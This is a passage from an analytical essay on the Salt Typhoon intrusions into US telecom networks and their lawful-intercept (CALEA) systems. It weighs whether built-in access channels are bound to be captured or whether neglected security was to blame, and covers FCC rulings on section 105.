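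Some devices still had these flaws four months after the Journal's story. In mid-February 2025, hackers who were probably from Salt Typhoon used the 2023 flaw on three devices belonging to a Canadian telecom company and copied their configuration files, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Such files are valuable because they can contain passwords in a form that is easy to crack.

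The hackers next set out to collect the logins of real administrators. Routers often check an administrator's password with a central server, and the hackers recorded this traffic using a diagnostic tool built into many routers. The traffic was sometimes unencrypted or only weakly protected. In at least one case the router's configuration contained the encryption key, in an encoding that anyone can reverse. The hackers also redirected some routers to a login server they controlled, so that administrators' login attempts went straight to them. The intruders in Athens had similarly relied on a maintenance feature, the correction areas in Ericsson's software.

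With working credentials, the hackers could log in to one device after another. They could also cross into other companies' networks, because carriers link their networks to each other and to large customers, and tend to trust traffic that arrives over those links. The hackers were willing to break into equipment whose owner did not interest them if it offered a path to someone who did.

The intruders then made themselves hard to remove by adding their own addresses to the lists of those allowed to connect and building encrypted tunnels that looked like normal traffic. They also cleared logs or switched logging off. Some broke into mail servers or administrators' accounts to see whether anyone had noticed them.

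Current and former officials have since confirmed parts of this picture. Michael Machtinger, the FBI's deputy assistant director for cyber intelligence, told a CyberScoop conference in February 2026 that "the most basic vulnerabilities" still provide the entry points, and that the FBI had not seen zero-days or other sophisticated tools in Salt Typhoon. Two former officials told Bloomberg that the hackers had not entered through SS7, an old and insecure protocol that telephone networks use to coordinate calls, although one said the hackers had used it for some early reconnaissance (Gallagher 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*).

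Even so, the advisory calls the initial means of access "a critical information gap". No agency has described how the hackers got from a carrier's routers into its wiretap system, either. They most likely used an administrator's stolen login, since they put so much effort into collecting such logins, and that would make it a case of impersonation. The rule that a carrier's employee must intervene before a tap starts would then be little help, since the software would treat an intruder using that employee's login as the employee. But the hackers could have exploited a flaw in the wiretap equipment itself, or altered its software as the intruders in Athens did.

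### What the hackers took

Officials have consistently listed three separate losses, and the evidence about the source differs for each. News reports often combine them, as if the hackers had taken everything through the wiretap system.

| What the hackers took | What officials have said | Is the wiretap system known to be the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretap information, possibly including lists of targets | The hackers copied select information covered by court-ordered requests | Very probably, since officials confirm access to that system, but they have not said exactly what the hackers copied or where it was |
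| Bulk call records | The hackers stole a huge number of records of who contacted whom, when and from where | No, and the carriers' ordinary customer records are a likelier source |
| The content of selected people's calls and texts | The hackers obtained the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics | No, and either the wiretap function or compromised routers could have supplied it |

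**Wiretap information.** Counterintelligence officers worry most about losing a list of the people under surveillance. The official wording does not quite confirm that the hackers took one. It refers to information "subject to" a request, which most naturally means the call data or conversations that a court had ordered the carrier to hand over, rather than the order or the list of targets. The difference may be small in practice, because intercepted calls also reveal whose calls they are. Either way, the hackers learned about at least some of the people American agencies were watching. This exposure is the only form of capture in the case that officials have more or less confirmed.

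How damaging the breach was depends on which taps the hackers could see. The FBI official said at the December briefing that CALEA also covers orders under Title I of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which the government uses to wiretap foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. A carrier's wiretap system could therefore include taps on suspected Chinese spies. The official would not say which FISA systems the hackers had accessed, so it is unclear whether they saw anything from Section 702, a separate programme under which carriers hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Fortune's *AT&T says its network is now clear after Salt Typhoon hack* (2024) reports that when AT&T acknowledged the breach in late December, it said the hackers had been trying to obtain information about foreign intelligence, which does not show whether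 they succeeded.

The hackers took call records in bulk. These records show where, when and with whom people communicated, but not what they said or wrote, a senior FBI official told reporters in December (The Hill). At a CyberScoop event in February 2025, Cynthia Kaiser, then a deputy assistant director in the FBI's cyber division, described a "gigantic and seemingly indiscriminate collection" that included children's records. A year later Machtinger said the hackers had taken information directly from "well over a million Americans" (Nextgov, *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts*).

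A wiretap system is an unlikely source for records on that scale, because it handles the communications of people named in court orders, few of whom are children. Carriers keep records of everyone's calls for billing and running their networks, so the hackers would not have needed the wiretap system to get them. The joint advisory lists customer records and call data held by providers among the things these hackers look for.

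In some cases the hackers intercepted call audio and text messages. Their targets included the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then running for president and vice-president, and of members of Kamala Harris's campaign, according to press reports that Senator Grassley cited in a letter to the Justice Department and the FBI. The White House believed the hackers were focusing on very senior government officials (Fortune (2024)). Kaiser's word "indiscriminate" referred to call records, which the hackers seem to have collected from almost anyone, though they seem to have listened to only a few people.

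Nobody has publicly established how the hackers listened. Nextgov wrote in February 2026 that they targeted top political officials "by accessing the government's 'lawful intercept' systems", but that is the reporter's summary, and the FBI did not make that connection in its statements. The Congressional Research Service had earlier written only that the hackers may have sought access to the wiretap systems to reach the candidates' communications. The joint advisory describes another plausible method, in which hackers copied traffic from specific customers' networks through routers they had compromised.

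The record does not show whether the hackers listened to the candidates' phones through a carrier's intercept function or through the routers, which is probably its most important gap for the comparison with AI. If they ordered taps through the intercept function, they used the powers of a sanctioned access channel, as the intruders in Athens did. If they listened through the routers, they are known only to have read from the channel, which would be the less dangerous form of capture for an AI override.

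### How many victims, and for how long

The published figures measure different things. By early December 2024, the hackers had broken into about 80 providers in the United States and abroad, according to Nextgov, and had accessed the communications of about 150 high-value targets, according to press reports. The White House had by then confirmed that at least eight American telecom companies were breached, and the count soon rose to nine. By August 2025, the FBI was citing more than 600 organisations in over 80 countries.

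The joint advisory lists government, transport, hotel and military networks among the targets. A hotel chain has no wiretap system to capture, so the increase from 80 providers to 600 organisations does not mean that the hackers had captured many more wiretap systems. It is also not known how many of the 150 people, if any, the hackers monitored through a wiretap system, so that figure is not a count of illegal wiretaps.

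Successive reports have put the start of the intrusions earlier and earlier. In December 2024 Nextgov described intrusions over several months, and in April 2025 it described a two-year period. The joint advisory traces the activity worldwide to at least 2021, and Nextgov reported in 2026 that the FBI had acknowledged a start no later than 2019. The estimates must differ partly because some cover all of the group's activity and others cover only its time inside American carriers. The only estimate of when the hackers first reached a wiretap system is the Journal's original one, which said they "might have" had access for "months or longer".

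American officials have been more definite about who was responsible. In January 2025 the US government sanctioned a Chinese national and a Sichuan-based cybersecurity company for their alleged part in the campaign. The joint advisory names three Chinese companies that it says supply products and services to China's military and Ministry of State Security. The Chinese embassy in Washington has rejected the accusation and told the United States to stop its own cyberattacks.

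### Getting the hackers out

In early December 2024, FBI and CISA officials said they could not be certain that the hackers were gone from the carriers' networks, because they did not yet know how far the intrusions went. AT&T announced on 28 December that its networks were clear. In February 2026, Nextgov reported that no one had yet confirmed that the hackers were fully removed from American networks, and Machtinger called the threat "still very, very much ongoing". By then Norway had reported break-ins at several organisations, and The Telegraph had reported that the group had targeted the phone calls of senior officials in Downing Street.

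It is difficult to confirm that these hackers are gone from a network because they keep several ways back in. Closing one does little and may alert them that someone is looking. The joint advisory recommends working out the full extent of their access before removing all of it at once. Vodafone Greece's removal order in 2005 also risked alerting the intruders there.

T-Mobile did better than most carriers. In 2024 its security chief, Jeff Simon, said the attack had come from the network of a fixed-line provider connected to T-Mobile's own, and that T-Mobile had quickly cut the connection. SecurityWeek reported him as saying the attackers had no access to customers' calls, voicemails or texts. Simon could not identify the attackers for certain but told Bloomberg the activity resembled Salt Typhoon's.

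More detail came out in August 2026. According to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg and TechCrunch, Simon's team had spent months searching for suspicious activity. When they found the compromised system, Simon and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the system's cable. Underhill (2026), in *T-Mobile Cuts Network Cable to Stop Salt Typhoon Hackers*, adds that the team had traced the activity to infrastructure connected to another telecom provider. That fits the 2024 account and is an example of hackers moving between companies over a trusted link.

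T-Mobile has the same duty under CALEA as AT&T and Verizon, but there is no public sign that the hackers reached its wiretap system. Hackers who break into a carrier evidently do not always reach its wiretap system, at least when the carrier is actively looking for intruders. However, most of this account comes from T-Mobile, which has a strong interest in presenting it favorably.

### Inquiries that stopped and documents that stayed secret

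The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major cyber incidents, was the body best placed to produce a full public account. It had begun to examine Salt Typhoon when the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. One of them told Axios that the review was still at an early stage. Katie Moussouris, a former member, expected that any successors would probably have to start from scratch, even with the interview notes, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* concluded that the dismissals had derailed the investigation.

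This was a serious loss for anyone trying to learn from the case. The review board might have published an account of the American wiretap systems like the parliamentary inquiry's account of Athens, and no other body has published anything comparable.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees telecoms, said in February 2026 that AT&T and Verizon were blocking the release of cyber intelligence documents about the breach. Those documents might show whether the hackers used the wiretap systems or only looked inside them. The carriers may have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a detailed report could help the next intruder, but they also have an interest in avoiding lawsuits and embarrassment. For four years, CISA also withheld an earlier report on weaknesses in American telecom networks.

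The House Select Committee on China opened an investigation in response to Salt Typhoon and subpoenaed three Chinese state-owned carriers that had refused to cooperate. Its report, *Stranger Pings* (2026), found that the three companies still had equipment and network connections in the United States after regulators had denied or revoked their licences. It also found unusual internet routing that coincided with notable Chinese hacks. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a network belonging to one of the companies appeared in the routes to servers used by Salt Typhoon.

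That is a weak reason for suspicion, because large carriers pass along enormous amounts of other people's traffic, and a network can lie on the path to a hacker's server without its owner knowing. Even if the Chinese carriers did help, we would learn about how the hackers reached American networks, not about what they did with the wiretap systems.

Some evidence of what the intruders did may no longer exist. Nextgov reported that many of the breached systems lacked proper logging, and the joint advisory describes hackers who deleted whatever logs they found. So the lack of public evidence that the intruders ordered their own wiretaps is not very reassuring. In Athens, the logs didn't reveal the taps either, and investigators found them only through backup copies of the exchange's memory.

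The carriers could have compared the taps in their systems, including any in old backups, with the court orders they had received, much as lists were compared in Ericsson's exchanges. A tap with no order would be strong evidence that the hackers had used the intercept function for themselves. Finding no such tap would be less conclusive, since the hackers could have deleted or hidden the entry. The carriers and the FBI may well have made this comparison, but neither is known to have published the result.

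## The view that a built-in access channel will sooner or later be captured

Several American security researchers had expected something like Salt Typhoon for years. More than four years before the first press reports, Susan Landau, a professor of cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, warned in *If We Build It (They Will Break In)* (2020) that when companies build in access for the police, hackers, criminals and foreign states will come too. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that such an attack "was inevitable". Schneier quoted his testimony with approval in *Arguing Against CALEA* (2025). Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, wrote to the FCC and the Justice Department that wiretap functions create an "irresistible target" for hackers and spies (Wyden, 2024).

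EFF (2024) argued that nobody can build a backdoor that lets in only the good guys, and Schneier (2024), in *China Possibly Hacking US "Lawful Access" Backdoor*, made much the same point. That is hard to dispute, since software responds to logins and commands, which an intruder can steal or forge. But it shows only that capture is possible. A bank vault can't judge people's intentions either, and most vaults never get robbed. Getting from "possible" to "inevitable" takes more premises, and the writings of Landau, Blaze and their colleagues supply most of them:

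1. The channel gives whoever controls it power over many people at once, so it attracts the ablest attackers.
2. The carrier does not need the channel for its own business, so it has little reason to pay for securing it.
3. The channel has to work in secret, so misuse looks like use.
4. Automation has removed most of the people who might have noticed.
5. The channel stays in place for decades, and attackers can keep trying.

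These writers say little about the role of time, but "sooner or later" depends on it.

### How well the premises hold up

The easiest part of this view to defend is the claim that access channels attract attackers. Landau told Congress in 2011 that a defence contractor with a weak network might lose thousands of files, whereas a weak telephone switch exposes the millions of communications that pass through it. The wiretap orders are valuable too. They would reveal information about China's own spies and, as *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (Landau, 2024) points out, would also show China which Russian and Iranian agents the United States had found.

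Intruders also have more to gain now that carriers have centralized their records of taps. In the 1980s carriers kept these records at local work centres, a few per city. Today a mobile carrier keeps them in a central database of hundreds of thousands of subscribers.

A channel with many legitimate users gives an intruder many people to impersonate. *Foreign Influence on Americans' Data Through the CLOUD Act* (Landau, 2025) makes this point about the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with government access. About 17,000 American police forces would have used the system, and somebody would have had to verify every user, court order and date.

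The argument about incentives goes back to 2005, when the FCC was extending CALEA to internet telephony. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, objected, as did Blaze and Landau. They argued together that an internet phone company can run its business well with faulty wiretap software, so it is unlikely to pay for very careful development. Few friendly outsiders would see the software and report its flaws. Criminals and spies would have the most reason to study it, and they would keep quiet about what they found. Vodafone Greece had similar priorities when it let billing data displace its command logs.

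A regulator could have changed those incentives. But Landau recalls asking FCC staff in 2011 whether their oversight of CALEA included threat modelling, the standard engineering practice of working out who might attack a system and how. She says they didn't understand the question for most of the meeting, then told her, "Oh my God, we never thought about this."

This premise describes a market and a regulator, and both can change. Landau herself recommends physical security tokens for anyone logging in, a rule that two people must approve access, and regular break-in tests by friendly engineers. These recommendations make sense only if carriers can reduce the risk.

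In her 2025 testimony, she describes a deeper cause that better incentives would not remove. Telephone networks are already too complex to secure completely, and a wiretap function adds to that complexity. Blaze adds that some of the flaws attackers will use have not been discovered, and others "have not yet even come into existence" (MeriTalk's *Salt Typhoon is a cybersecurity wake up call experts say*). Even if a carrier fixed every flaw today, its next upgrade would introduce new ones.

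Secrecy probably does more to prolong a capture than to cause one. Customers complain about missing text messages, as they did in Athens, but not about a tap that works. A carrier can still detect misuse by comparing the running taps with the court orders, and it can do so without telling the public anything.

The evidence on automation is mixed. A traditional tap required someone to attach wires to the target's line. *Signaling vulnerabilities in wiretapping systems* (Sherr, Cronin and colleagues, 2005) reports that under the CALEA standard, once a carrier and a police force have set up a connection, starting another tap only requires configuring the carrier's equipment. The Washington Times (2025) reported Blaze's testimony that wiretaps used to involve a person and no longer do. Companies now manage switches remotely, often over the internet, and send tap results over the internet instead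 of dedicated lines. Other companies act as clearing houses between carriers and police, which gives intruders one more place to break in.

Since CALEA still requires a carrier's employee to intervene, Blaze presumably means that the employee now does so at a keyboard. Landau thinks it is easier to hack a system than to find and corrupt an insider. That seems right, but the older arrangements were not safe either. Landau herself reports that the hacker Kevin Poulsen got into the wiretap databases of the telephone company PacBell before CALEA existed.

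### The warnings, from 1994 onwards

Some early warnings match what happened much more closely than others. Landau begins with David Farber, later the FCC's chief technologist, who testified while Congress was debating CALEA in 1994. Farber said that rewriting the telephone network's software in three years would be hard, and that the bugs in much simpler systems showed the "opportunities for chaos". He mainly feared that the network would break down, not that spies would take over the taps, and no breakdown on that scale is known to have followed.

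Wyden says in the letter that other experts, whom he doesn't name, warned at the hearings that hackers and foreign intelligence services would target the wiretap functions. Louis Freeh, then director of the FBI, told Congress that such fears were "unfounded and misplaced".

In 1997 the American Civil Liberties Union, EFF and the Electronic Privacy Information Center objected to putting CALEA into effect before the industry had settled its security procedures. Another comment to the FCC that year asked for specific defences, including authentication, audit trails and intrusion detection. The FCC declined, saying it did not want to "micro-manage" the companies. The Salt Typhoon breaches later supported this warning, since many of the breached systems lacked proper logging.

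The 2005 warnings are the most impressive because they came before the public knew about the Athens break-in. *Security, Wiretapping, and the Internet* (Landau, 2005) calls the extension of CALEA to internet telephony dangerous to network security and a risk to national security. In their objection that same year, Bellovin, Blaze and Landau named foreign spies among those who would want to subvert the taps. Intruders had by then already done this in Athens, but the Greek government did not tell the public until February 2006, so the three researchers seem to have worked out the danger from general principles.

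Later warnings about the United States were still forecasts, but the experts who made them knew that a wiretap system had already been captured in Athens. In a lecture, Bellovin (2010) asked whether someone who hacked a wiretap platform could use it to spy on other people, and then discussed the Greek case. *CALEA II* (Adida, Anderson and colleagues, 2013), written by twenty experts including Blaze, Landau and Schneier, describes the risks of extending wiretap requirements to the devices and software at each end of a communication.

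### What testers found in wiretap equipment

Three examinations of wiretap equipment before 2024 turned up flaws, though only one is publicly known to have found a way for outsiders to run taps.

Sherr and colleagues, a University of Pennsylvania team that included Blaze, worked from published documents and equipment they had bought openly, some of it second-hand. They found that people under surveillance could send sounds down their own telephone lines that made the police equipment stop recording or log false numbers. Some of these tricks worked on virtually all systems of the older type and on at least some built to the CALEA standard. The FBI and the Justice Department had asked for one of the vulnerable features. The basic mistake was that the equipment accepted control signals on the same channel as the conversation, a flaw hobbyists had used in the 1960s to cheat AT&T out of long-distance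 charges.

Someone who defeats a tap on their own phone can't listen to anyone else, so this was not capture. The study is better evidence that nobody was checking the security of these systems. It appeared eleven years after CALEA, and the researchers thought it might be the first independent security analysis of modern telephone wiretaps. They found the flaws quickly, without trying to be thorough. They also found no widely agreed list of the attacks a wiretap system should withstand. The CALEA standard required carriers to secure the computers that manage taps without specifying how, and it did not require authentication on the links that carry the results to the police.

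In 2010, IBM researcher Tom Cross reviewed Cisco's published design for wiretaps on internet equipment and found weaknesses that could let hackers carry out illegal taps, according to OpenNet Initiative's *How Legal Wiretaps Could Let Hackers In* (2010). Landau's 2020 essay also says Cross showed that service providers had put the flawed design into use. Neither account says that anyone had exploited it. Cross chose Cisco because no other company had published its design, and he suspected that the others had similar flaws. Cisco's design may therefore have been no worse than its competitors' designs, and publishing it gave outsiders a chance to find the problem.

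The NSA had to test telephone switches before the Defense Department could use them. In 2011 Dickie George, former technical director of the NSA's information assurance division, told Landau that the agency had found security problems in every switch that manufacturers submitted. The manufacturers presumably expected these switches to pass.

But the source is a private conversation, and Landau has described it in slightly different ways. Her 2020 essay quotes George as saying that the problems were in the "CALEA-compliant implementation", which would put them in the wiretap function. Her 2024 and 2025 articles mention only problems with the switches. The difference matters because competent testers can find some flaw in almost any large piece of software, and a flaw elsewhere in the switch would be weak evidence about wiretapping. Landau also does not say how many switches the NSA tested,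 how serious the problems were, or whether the manufacturers fixed them before selling the switches.

### Why forecasts count for more than explanations

After a break-in, an analyst knows which part of the system failed and can nearly always find a reason why it was bound to fail. If Salt Typhoon had stolen only billing records, someone would have argued persuasively that their theft was inevitable. A successful forecast of the weak point is valuable because it could have been wrong.

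An event supports one view over another to the extent that the event would be more likely if the first view were true. Freeh's assurances implied that hackers were unlikely to get into the wiretap systems, whereas Landau, Blaze and Bellovin thought it likely, so the breach is good evidence for their view over his. It is much weaker evidence for their view over the view that carriers neglect the security of everything they own, because someone who held that view would have expected the same breach.

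The forecasts also deserve somewhat less credit. Landau's 2024 article is a list of warnings that came true, compiled by someone who had issued several of them. A proper score would also count the channels that, by the same reasoning, intruders should have captured by now but haven't. The forecasts were also broad. The United States has a great many switches, and predicting that somebody will eventually break into one of them is much easier than predicting a break-in at a particular carrier in a particular decade.

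Some of the same people have claimed more since the breach than the evidence supports. Landau wrote in November 2024 that the breach "almost certainly" happened because of CALEA, and Schneier described the wiretap systems as the access that Salt Typhoon had used to spy on Americans. In December, the FBI said that at two victims the hackers had explored other parts of the network before reaching the wiretap systems. The original forecast still holds, because it said only that outsiders would get into the wiretap functions, which they did, and not that they would enter the network that way.

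### A prediction without a date

The main objection to this view is that no observation could refute it, because it has no deadline. If a channel goes thirty years without a known capture, a believer can say that the capture is still to come, or that it has happened and nobody has noticed.

Suppose that the chance of someone capturing a given channel in any one year is fixed at *p*, independently of other years. The chance of at least one capture in *n* years is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 2%, this is about 18% over ten years, 45% over thirty and 87% over a century. If *p* is 0.1%, it is only 3% over thirty years. Any fixed *p* above zero makes capture practically certain given enough time, but that may be much longer than the carrier keeps the equipment.

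The yearly chance of capture need not stay fixed. If it starts at 2% and halves every year, the total chance never exceeds about 4%, however long the channel lasts. Someone who calls capture inevitable is therefore claiming that the yearly chance is substantial and will not shrink much. The reasons for thinking so are the premises about incentives and complexity, that attackers keep improving, carriers have little reason to keep up, and each upgrade brings new flaws.

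The best reply to the objection is that people can test the view without waiting for a disaster. Landau conceded to Congress in 2025 that the link between built-in access and weaker security is "not a mathematical theorem", but a generalisation from engineering experience can still be tested. If the view is right, competent testers who examine a sample of wiretap systems should find serious flaws in most of them. The Pennsylvania team, Cross and the NSA could all have found sound equipment, but none of them did. There would be good reason to doubt the view if future testers mostly found nothing serious, or if auditors compared taps with court orders at a hundred carriers for ten years and found no illegal taps.

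Testing is also a better check than waiting, because a weakness that the government requires can stay hidden for a long time. In the 1990s, US export rules pushed companies towards weak encryption in products they sold abroad. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but the software that secures web connections kept a weak mode so that old browsers would still work. In 2015, researchers found a way to force modern browsers and websites into that mode. By Landau's account, 36% of servers were vulnerable, including the NSA's website and the FBI's site for tips. Connections had been vulnerable through fifteen years without a known attack, and nobody knows whether criminals had found the method before the researchers did.

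This reply makes the view testable, but the tests measure only how often wiretap systems have flaws. A flaw leads to capture only if a capable attacker finds it, can reach it and wants to use it. Even if every system examined had flaws, the yearly chance of capture could be 20% or 0.2%.

### What Blaze asked Congress to change

Blaze attached a condition to his own use of "inevitable", telling the subcommittee that something like Salt Typhoon would probably happen again "unless significant changes are made". In his written testimony, quoted at length in *Matt Blaze* (Muffett, 2025), he describes a wiretap interface in every switch as effectively "an open invitation to foreign adversaries". But he also calls court-authorised wiretaps an important tool, and his minimum demands stop well short of abolishing them. He wants CALEA to require rigorous security testing, repeated as carriers introduce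 new services and equipment. He also wants the wiretap functions off by default, because they can currently be enabled even in facilities with no active taps. Muffett thinks these demands leave too much leeway.

The case for testing is strong. A small university team with second-hand equipment quickly found serious flaws, so a funded programme would surely find more. Mandatory tests would also give carriers the incentive they now lack.

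Turning the wiretap functions off would not reliably stop intruders from using them. The function was dormant at Vodafone Greece, and the intruders activated it with their own code. An intruder with an administrator's login could probably turn it on too, though activation at a facility with no court orders would be an obvious trigger for an alarm. Carriers would be better protected if they left the software out of the switch until an order arrived and then had a technician install it on site, but each new tap would take longer to start.

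## The view that neglected security, and not the channel, was to blame

In demanding testing, Blaze assumes that carriers could protect their wiretap systems much better than they do. Many officials agree but are more optimistic. They believe the breaches happened because companies neglected ordinary security, and that a carrier with good basic security could safely keep a wiretap function for as long as the police needed one.

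### The case for ordinary neglect

There is good American evidence for this view. The hackers exploited publicly known flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses", according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), a draft order on telecom security. These included default passwords, which a carrier can change without giving up wiretapping.

In January 2025 the FCC listed basic practices that it thought carriers needed. They match the hackers' known methods closely.

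| What the hackers exploited | What the FCC wanted carriers to do |
|---|---|
| Default usernames and passwords | Change default passwords and set a minimum strength |
| Published flaws in routers | Patch known flaws |
| Administrators' passwords copied from network traffic | Require multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password |
| Logins that opened one device after another | Limit each login to what that person's role requires |

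These practices would have made the break-ins harder, but it is less certain that they would have protected the wiretap systems, because no agency has explained how the hackers got into those systems from the rest of the network.

Differences between carriers also support this view. T-Mobile's staff were looking for intruders and apparently kept them out of its wiretap system, as we would expect if vigilance made the difference, though this is only one company.

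The Athens case fits this view less well. Vodafone Greece was careless: it had no audit layer, kept logs only briefly, and didn't check call records for suspicious patterns. But these failures better explain why the taps lasted so long than how they began. The intruders were highly skilled and may have had inside help or even the government's permission, so better passwords would probably not have kept them out. Leaving the unused intercept function out of the exchange would have made their work much harder, but that is a change to the channel itself.

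Ericsson testified that it told Vodafone about the function. If so, Vodafone had the chance to guard it, but this doesn't show that a well-run carrier could have kept it safe.

Neglected security and the wiretap channel can both be causes of the same breach, since an intruder needs a way in and a wiretap system to capture. People who blame neglect are mostly claiming that poor security is easier to fix than the channel is to remove, so the dispute depends on whether carriers and regulators will actually fix poor security.

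### What the FBI meant by "responsibly managed"

After the breach, the FBI asked carriers to improve their security but continued to support built-in access. In December 2024, American agencies issued a warning and security guidance jointly with agencies in Australia, Canada and New Zealand (Fortune, 2024). Bryan Vorndran, an FBI assistant director, urged organisations to adopt the recommended measures and report suspicious activity (The Washington Times, 2024).

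Jeff Greene of CISA also advised the public that "encryption is your friend," The Intercept reported. The FBI worded its advice more carefully, recommending phones that get timely updates, protection against phishing and "responsibly-managed encryption", according to Lostri, Rozenshtein and colleagues' *Susan Landau and Alan Rozenshtein Debate End-to-End Encryption (Again!)* (2024), a podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare.

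The qualification matters because of end-to-end encryption, in which only the people communicating hold the keys, so the company carrying the messages can't read them, even under a court order. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, had explained the bureau's position two years earlier, in a statement quoted in Techdirt's *FBI Director Chris Wray Still Won’t Shut The Fuck Up* (2022). The FBI wanted providers that manage encrypted data to be able to decrypt it and hand it over in response to legal process. Wray denied that this was a "backdoor", but it would be another sanctioned access channel.

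About two weeks after the FBI confirmed that hackers had accessed carriers' wiretap systems, Katie Noyes, an FBI section chief, spoke at a United Nations internet meeting in Riyadh. She said the bureau supported encryption but wanted companies to manage it "much like in telecommunications". Knodel (2024), who was on the same panel, criticised this remark in *The FBI Wants You to Know it Has Not Changed its Position* and argued that the breach should have made the FBI reconsider.

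Landau answered the FBI's phrase sarcastically: "CALEA was responsibly managed also, right?" The FBI could reply that carriers had managed their wiretap systems irresponsibly, and that it was asking for something better. It would then need to explain what would produce responsible management, since CALEA had not done so in thirty years, even with a federal regulator overseeing it.

In the Lawfare episode, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department official who had disagreed with Landau about encryption for years, conceded a "pretty conclusive victory" to Landau. One reason was that the police had managed better than expected by hacking into phones, without built-in access. Another was the "CALEA disaster", which Rozenshtein called a reminder of the worst case. Rozenshtein conceded only the argument about encryption and did not propose removing wiretap functions from telephone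 networks.

### The warning that CISA withheld

If the carriers' weaknesses were ordinary, someone should have noticed them before 2024. A report commissioned by CISA did find "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telecom networks in June 2022. It called the situation "perilous" and warned that attackers could readily compromise the networks from anywhere in the world. CISA kept the 111-page report from the public for four years. The Electronic Privacy Information Center sued for it and published a redacted version in November 2026. Gallagher described the findings and the fight over publication for Bloomberg.

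Much of the report concerns SS7, the old protocol for coordinating calls. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, replied that the findings were not new, that 4G and 5G networks do not use SS7, and that carriers had already dealt with the problem. But according to EPIC, the report also covers flaws in Diameter, a newer protocol that does a similar job in 4G networks.

CISA said it had not adopted the recommendations because the report lacked the information needed to verify its technical claims. That is a good reason to check the claims, but it does little to justify keeping them secret for four years. Kevin Briggs, a former senior CISA official who had helped to commission the report, said superiors had blocked its release because its criticism of the carriers' security and its call for more regulation would have hurt CISA's relationship with the industry.

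Wyden argued that if CISA had published the report in 2022, Congress could have imposed mandatory standards in time to prevent Salt Typhoon. This is doubtful because the hackers were already active by then and apparently did not get in through SS7, so the standards would have had to cover routers and passwords too. Mandatory standards might still have limited the damage.

The 2022 report supports the view that neglected security was to blame, because the weaknesses it describes are not in the wiretap functions. But CISA's handling of the report makes it seem less likely that the neglect will be fixed. The agency had a warning and, if Briggs is right, put its relationship with the carriers first.

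### Two rulings on section 105

In January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC tried to make better security a legal duty. Section 105 of CALEA allows taps within a carrier's "switching premises" only with lawful authorisation. The FCC reasoned that carriers must therefore prevent all unauthorised interception, whoever attempts it.

The FCC thought carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic security practices across the whole company. Even a well-protected switch is vulnerable if an intruder can reach it from an office computer or a supplier's system. This fits the FBI's account of the route the hackers took at two victims.

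The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC also proposed rules that would require carriers, broadcasters, satellite companies and others to write and carry out plans for managing security risks.

CTIA and two other trade associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. EPIC defended it at a meeting with the FCC in July 2025, together with staff from the consumer group Public Knowledge and the free-market think tank R Street Institute (EPIC, 2025). On 20 November the FCC, now under Brendan Carr, voted 2–1 to rescind the ruling (Axios, *FCC rolls back telecom cybersecurity rules*).

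The majority argued on legal grounds that the FCC had read too much into section 105. It said the words "within its switching premises" limit the duty to one part of the network, and that courts have generally taken "interception" to mean capturing a communication in transit, which leaves out stored data. It also said the FCC can't enforce the statute directly without first writing rules.

The argument about switching premises is strong because the limit is in the text of the law. But the majority also withdrew the proposed rules before the public could comment on them. Anna Gomez, the dissenting commissioner, had suggested a bipartisan process to improve the rules. The majority declined and said it preferred narrower measures to a single set of rules for every licensee.

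Carr and the majority thought cooperation would do more to prevent another breach than a general duty would. Agencies and carriers would share what they knew about attackers, and the FCC would write specific rules where it saw a need, as it had for undersea cables. They argued that a general duty gave carriers no guidance on which weaknesses to fix first and could burden companies that faced little risk. Carr also said officials had warned that regulating then would discourage carriers from cooperating. Prevelakis and Spinellis had a similar worry about the fines on Vodafone.

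USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), issued with CTIA and the cable industry's association, welcomed the vote because it preserved companies' "agility". But the majority did not rule out further regulation. *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* supported the rescission and promised monitoring, enforcement and future rules "where appropriate".

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* argued that companies had too little incentive to fix their weaknesses and that only an enforceable duty would change this. Gomez said that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop state-sponsored hackers, and that after another breach nobody would have a standard for judging what the carrier should have done. She added that none of the majority's other measures, including the rules for undersea cables, would have prevented Salt Typhoon.

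Both sides treated the problem as fixable, and neither suggested removing the wiretap functions. Their agreement is weak evidence that a fix exists, because the FCC implements CALEA and cannot repeal it. Even a commissioner who thought the functions were impossible to secure would have had to choose a way to secure them.

The trade associations sounded less confident. They told the FCC that the hackers had "unlimited resources against which private sector companies alone cannot defend themselves". That is hard to reconcile with "avoidable weaknesses", since logging in with a default password takes few resources. But the associations may be right about the next attack. A capable intelligence service has little reason to use up its zero-days while published flaws still work. If carriers fixed those flaws, the same hackers might switch to harder methods. Better security would then make capture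 rarer and more difficult, but might not prevent it.

The rescission may not be final. *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a July decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that the rescission was itself a rule that the FCC had to submit to Congress, which it had not done. Submission would give Congress 60 days to use special procedures to overturn the rescission. GAO did not decide which reading of section 105 was right.

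### Whether neglect comes with the channel

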